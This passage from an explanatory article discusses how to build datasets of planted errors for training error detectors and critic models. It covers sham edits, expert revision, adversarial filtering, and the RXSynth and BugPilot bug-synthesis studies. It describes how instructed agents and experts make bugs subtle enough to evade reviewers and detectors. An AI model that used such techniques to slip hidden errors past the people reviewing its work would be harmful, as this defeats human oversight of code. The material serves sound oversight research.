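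The ablations, which changed one part of the method at a time, never removed the blending, so how much it contributed to the 0.972 is unknown. One ablation kept the blending but chose patches the way an older method, CutPaste, does. The score fell from 0.902 to 0.563 for screws, not far above guessing, and from 0.952 to 0.846 for capsules. Hiding a patch's edges evidently helps little if the patch is the wrong size or in the wrong place.

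Blending can also leave traces. The software that Schlüter and colleagues used sometimes produced artifacts in pictures of objects when there was sharp contrast near the patch's border, so they used a different blending setting for objects than for textures. They also admit that their anomalies still look artificial to people.

Results from a rival method, DRAEM, suggest that synthetic anomalies needn't be realistic, as its developers argue. DRAEM pastes in textures from an unrelated collection and still scored 0.980. However, it has a second network that first reconstructs the image without the anomaly, and without that network it scored 0.939. Realistic anomalies may matter most to a detector that has to judge the image directly, as most error detectors judge text.

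### Regenerating everything after the error

A planted error often clashes with what follows it, as in the math solutions where Taşaltı and colleagues changed only the final number. One way to remove the clash is to cut the output off right after the error and have a model continue from there. The later steps then build on the mistake, as they usually would after a natural one.

Everything before the error stays the same. In the `best_window` version with the edit trace, the line that defines `n` comes before the faulty loop, so the leftover variable would remain. The planted step may also still be one that the model was unlikely to write, and the models trained by Wu and colleagues probably used that cue.

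The continuation can undo the error, too. Suppose the tamperer changes the opening loop to `range(k - 1)`, so that it adds up one value too few. The model that continues the code can start the second loop at `k - 1`, add each new value before comparing the totals, and subtract the oldest value afterwards. With a suitable starting value for `best`, the function is then correct and the changed loop is no longer an error. Tsui found that models rarely correct mistakes in their own answers, so this may not happen often, but the builder still has to rerun the tests.

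To make the clean class, the builder should cut correct outputs at similar points and have the same model continue them under the same settings. Otherwise the continuation itself can reveal the planted error, as it did in the Who&When Pro game logs, where the model's reasoning stopped right after the error.

### Sham edits in the training data

Sham edits are useful in training as well as in tests, because when correct outputs also contain edits, an edit alone no longer indicates a mistake. Huang and colleagues paired every false statement with a harmless one in their test of reward models, but they did not train on such pairs. The best support for training on them comes from Gardner and colleagues, who calculated that editing removes a dataset's bias only if about half of the edits change the label. Making one harmful and one harmless edit to each original meets that condition.

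Adding sham edits to only some of the clean outputs leaves the trace useful to a detector. In the invented dataset from earlier, 70% of tampered outputs and 10% of clean ones carry a trace. Suppose sham edits leave the trace as often as planted errors do, and the builder adds them to half of the clean outputs. The trace then appears in 40% of clean outputs, and a detector that relies on it alone still has a balanced accuracy of 65%, the same as the detector that checks the work. The trace becomes useless only when every clean output contains a sham edit.

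At that point, though, the training set contains no untouched outputs, which are what the detector will see in use. If the builder adds untouched outputs that are all correct, the detector can learn to pass any output that lacks a trace. Some of the untouched outputs must therefore be wrong, so a small collection of natural errors is useful here.

For critics, the tampered outputs need sham edits too, because a critic can use a trace to work out where to look. In the earlier 40-line answer, a trace narrowed the search to five lines, so a critic that commented on four of them found the planted error 80% of the time. If the builder adds four harmless edits elsewhere in the answer, the traces might point to 25 lines, and the critic would find the error 16% of the time, compared with 10% when there is no trace.

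Sham edits can teach a critic to overlook small flaws. Many programmers would like a reviewer to mention an unused variable, for example, but a critic trained on hundreds of functions with unused variables, all labeled "correct", will learn to ignore them.

### Flaws revised by experts

Another remedy is to have experts improve the planted errors by hand. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 draft a flawed solution to each of 198 graduate-level science questions. They then asked twenty experts, 17 of them with relevant doctorates, to make the errors subtler, so that the solutions could fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet and check the calculations. The experts changed 165 of the drafts and accepted the other 33. In 19 cases, the researchers changed the answer choices, most often because the experts could not write an adequate deceptive argument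 for any of the existing ones.

Expert revision should remove implausible mistakes and reduce traces of the model's habits, but it can add a new trace if the experts revise one class more than the other. Here they revised 83% of the flawed solutions but only 24% of the correct ones (45 of 191), which the same model had drafted by arranging the question writers' explanations into numbered steps. If the experts' wording were recognisable, a detector could reach a balanced accuracy of 80% by flagging every revised solution. This matters less than it would in a training set, because the researchers built the dataset to evaluate models. Having the experts reword the correct solutions as well could reduce the problem.

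Besides taking experts' time, removing the traces can shrink the dataset. For another dataset in the group, Recchia and colleagues started from 187 questions with worked solutions, had GPT-4 corrupt the solutions, and then reviewed and revised each one by hand. Only 95 questions remained, because some of the originals contained mistakes or too little detail to check, and in other cases the model hadn't introduced a reasonable error. Four of the corrupted solutions they kept still reached the right answer.

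### Several tamperers, with some held out

If ten tamperers each plant a tenth of the errors, no single habit appears in many outputs. This makes each habit harder to learn, but a detector with enough data can learn all ten. Keeping some tamperers out of the training set lets the developer notice when the detector is learning habits instead of errors, and stop training, but it doesn't remove the traces either.

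Baugh, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Many tasks make light work*, used this method for medical images. They created five kinds of synthetic anomaly: patches from the same image collection, patches from an unrelated one, two opposite distortions of shape, and a smooth change in brightness. They trained each network on some kinds and used the others to monitor it for overfitting, so they didn't need real anomalies for this.

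In their main experiment, Baugh and colleagues trained five networks, each on one kind of anomaly, and combined their predictions. On real chest X-rays, average precision was 78.4, compared with 65.8 for the earlier method of Schlüter and colleagues and 50 for guessing. Average precision summarises how many alarms are correct across all cutoffs. Baugh and colleagues credit the synthetic validation, but combining the networks helped too, since the five averaged only 74.7 individually.

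Training on more kinds of anomaly had opposite effects in two settings. On chest X-rays, the average score of a single network rose from 74.7 with one kind to 79.2 with four. On brain scans, the combined networks' score for marking tumours fell from 76.2 to 52.5. Baugh and colleagues suggest that the networks had become too sensitive. The networks had learned what is normal from high-resolution research scans, but the test scans came from hospitals, so a sensitive network may have flagged harmless differences between the two kinds of scan. An error detector could fail in the same way if it trained on one model's clean answers and then reviewed another's.

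The five kinds of anomaly are also probably more varied than five language models would be. Proebsting and Poliak found that habits learned from one language model's sentences carried over to another's, so a good mixture would also include people and simple programs.

### Filtering out predictable examples

Adversarial filtering removes examples whose labels are too easy to predict. Unlike sham edits, it doesn't require anyone to know how the traces arise. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied a version called AFLite. It first trains a language model on a small part of the data, sets that part aside and uses the model to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers. Then it repeats the following steps:

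1. Split the examples at random many times, each time training a simple linear classifier on one part and predicting the labels of the rest.
2. Give each example a score equal to the share of those predictions that were right.
3. Remove the examples with the highest scores, provided that they exceed a set threshold.

The process stops when too few examples exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

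On SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs with telltale hypotheses, AFLite kept 182,000 of 550,000 examples. A strong model's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, while people still did well. To test whether models learned better habits from the filtered data, Le Bras and colleagues trained one model on each version and tested both on HANS, which checks whether a model relies on shared words to judge that one sentence follows from another. On the two hardest kinds of item, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3% and from 21.7% to 38.5%. Training on a random third of SNLI gave only 19.6% and 13.8%, so the gain came from the choice of examples. On seven other groups of test items, training on the filtered data changed accuracy by less than three points.

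Filtering discards a lot of data. The invented dataset has 1,000 outputs in each class, but only 100 clean outputs have the trace and 300 tampered outputs lack it. To make the trace equally common in two classes of equal size, a builder can keep at most 100 outputs with the trace and 300 without it from each class, which leaves 800 of the 2,000 outputs. Sham edits could make the same trace useless without discarding any outputs, if the builder knew how to reproduce the trace.

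The main objection to filtering is that it can remove examples that are predictable for a good reason. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) points out that filtering can eliminate coverage of skills that the task requires but the filtering model already has. A function missing its `return best` is easy to recognise as wrong, so a strong filter would remove it along with the functions that have odd spacing. A critic trained on the remaining examples might never see obvious mistakes, which real programmers do make.

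Disputed examples are also hard to predict, so filtering tends to keep them. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtered test sets contain disproportionately many examples that human annotators disagree on. In a set of planted errors, these would include changes that may not be errors.

A weaker filter would discard fewer useful examples. A classifier given only spacing, variable names and line counts has little information about whether a loop bound is right, so most of the examples it can predict are predictable from traces. But it would miss the subtler traces that a large model can use.

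The builder also has to treat both classes alike. OpenAI accepted a planted bug only if a critic had missed it, a filter that applied only to the tampered answers. Part of *FindTheFlaws* has the same flaw. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 plant a bug in a correct solution to each of 650 programming problems. They chose 325 problems where GPT-4 then failed to recognise the solution as flawed, and kept the flawed versions. The correct solutions came from the other 325 problems. If bugs are harder to spot in longer or more difficult programs, the two halves contain different sorts of problem, and a detector could do better than chance from the task description alone. Using both versions of every problem would have avoided this.

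### Bugs that resemble real ones

A builder can also try to make planted errors resemble natural ones from the start. Eslamloo and Roy (2026) tried this in *RXSynth* for Java bugs that crash a running program. Four existing collections contained 3,202 real bugs, but only 170 pairs of buggy and repaired methods suited their purpose. They showed real pairs to language models as examples, compared how closely each model's output matched the structure of real bugs, and then chose a model to generate the full dataset of 4,275 pairs. They ran a sample of 500 pairs and confirmed 84.2% as valid.

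The synthetic methods were structurally close to the real ones, although the model shortened examples of more than about 20 statements and left out some incidental code around the bug. Length remained an obvious cue. Repairs usually add code, such as a check for a missing value, so the buggy method in a pair tends to be shorter. Eslamloo and Roy trained two small code models on synthetic pairs and had them pick the buggy method in real pairs. The models were right 70.4% and 74.8% of the time, compared with 84.7% for a rule that just picks the shorter method.

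On the 36 real pairs where the repair didn't add length, both small trained models did about as well as guessing. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right more than 94% of the time on the same pairs, so stronger models could detect the bugs. The small models had probably learned mostly to judge by length.

No amount of screening for likeness could have removed this cue, because real repairs have it as well. It helps only when a detector sees both versions, and a reviewer of new code sees one. When Eslamloo and Roy showed the trained detectors a single method, the area under the curve was only about 0.55 to 0.64. (One detector reached 0.83 when its training data included synthetic bugs modelled on the very bugs in the test, which is another kind of leak.)

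### Errors that nobody meant to make

A builder can avoid planting errors by having a model attempt real work and keeping its failures. Pham and colleagues deleted the bodies of functions and classes in working projects and had a language model rewrite them from the remaining context. One rewritten class used a slightly different encoding function from the original, which made a test fail. A programmer who didn't know the library well could easily make the same mistake.

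Of 21,804 rewritten versions, Pham and colleagues kept the 9,459 that ran but failed a test. They discarded the rest, which either passed every test or failed to compile. The versions that passed would be valuable for training an error detector. The same model wrote them by the same procedure as the buggy ones, so the detector couldn't use the model's style to identify the bugs. The passing versions would need further checking, since a function can pass its tests and still be wrong.

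In *BugPilot*, Sonwane and colleagues compared accidental and deliberate bugs directly. They gave a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 access to 128 open-source projects. In one condition, the agent had to plant a bug. In the other, it had to invent and add a new feature without disturbing what already worked. The researchers recorded a bug if the feature broke an existing test.

The instructions probably explain much of the lack of variety in the deliberate bugs. They were to write bugs that are hard to find by reading the code, and the suggested examples were hidden state changes and objects that several parts of a program share by mistake. Most of the resulting bugs were of these kinds. SNLI's crowd workers had similarly followed the examples in their guidelines.

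Sonwane and colleagues measured the value of each kind of bug by training a 32-billion-parameter model to repair code. They trained it first on about 5,600 successful repairs of bugs from two existing datasets, then on 1,200 more repairs of one kind of bug. They tested it on 500 real problems from GitHub and averaged three runs. Before the extra training, the model solved 49.9% of the problems.

| Source of the extra bugs | Average size of the change, in tokens | Bugs solved by Claude Sonnet 4 | Real problems solved after training |
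|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed human edits (R2E-Gym) | 353 | 63.5% | 50.7% |
| Rules and model rewrites (SWE-smith) | 598 | 65.9% | 50.5% |
| Planted on instruction | 435 | 54.6% | 49.9% |
| Accidents while adding a feature | 4,376 | 41.4% | 51.9% |

The deliberate bugs added nothing to the average, and the share of problems that the model solved in all three runs fell from 37.0% to 33.0%. The accidental bugs raised that share to 39.4%, but they raised the average by only two points, or about ten problems out of 500. A 14-billion-parameter model did not improve with the same kind of training on accidental bugs, going from 41.1% to 40.4%. Reinforcement learning on the accidental bugs gave slightly better results, 52.4% for the larger model and 42.2% for the smaller.

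The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intention. The accidental bugs came with changes ten times as large, spread over an average of 4.2 files instead of 1.3. They were also harder for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, but not for GPT-4o, which solved 18.5% of them and 13.4% of the deliberate ones. The gain could therefore be due to size or difficulty rather than the lack of a tamperer. The experiment also measured only repair, where the model receives a report of the bug and doesn't have to decide whether one exists.

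Each accidental bug comes with a new feature that adds about 400 lines on average, so a detector trained on these bugs alongside untouched projects could learn to flag any large addition. The right clean examples would be features that the same agent added without breaking anything. According to a diagram of the procedure, however, when the tests still pass, the agent has to keep changing the code until one fails. This turns potential clean examples into buggy ones, and it means that some of the bugs may not have been entirely accidental.
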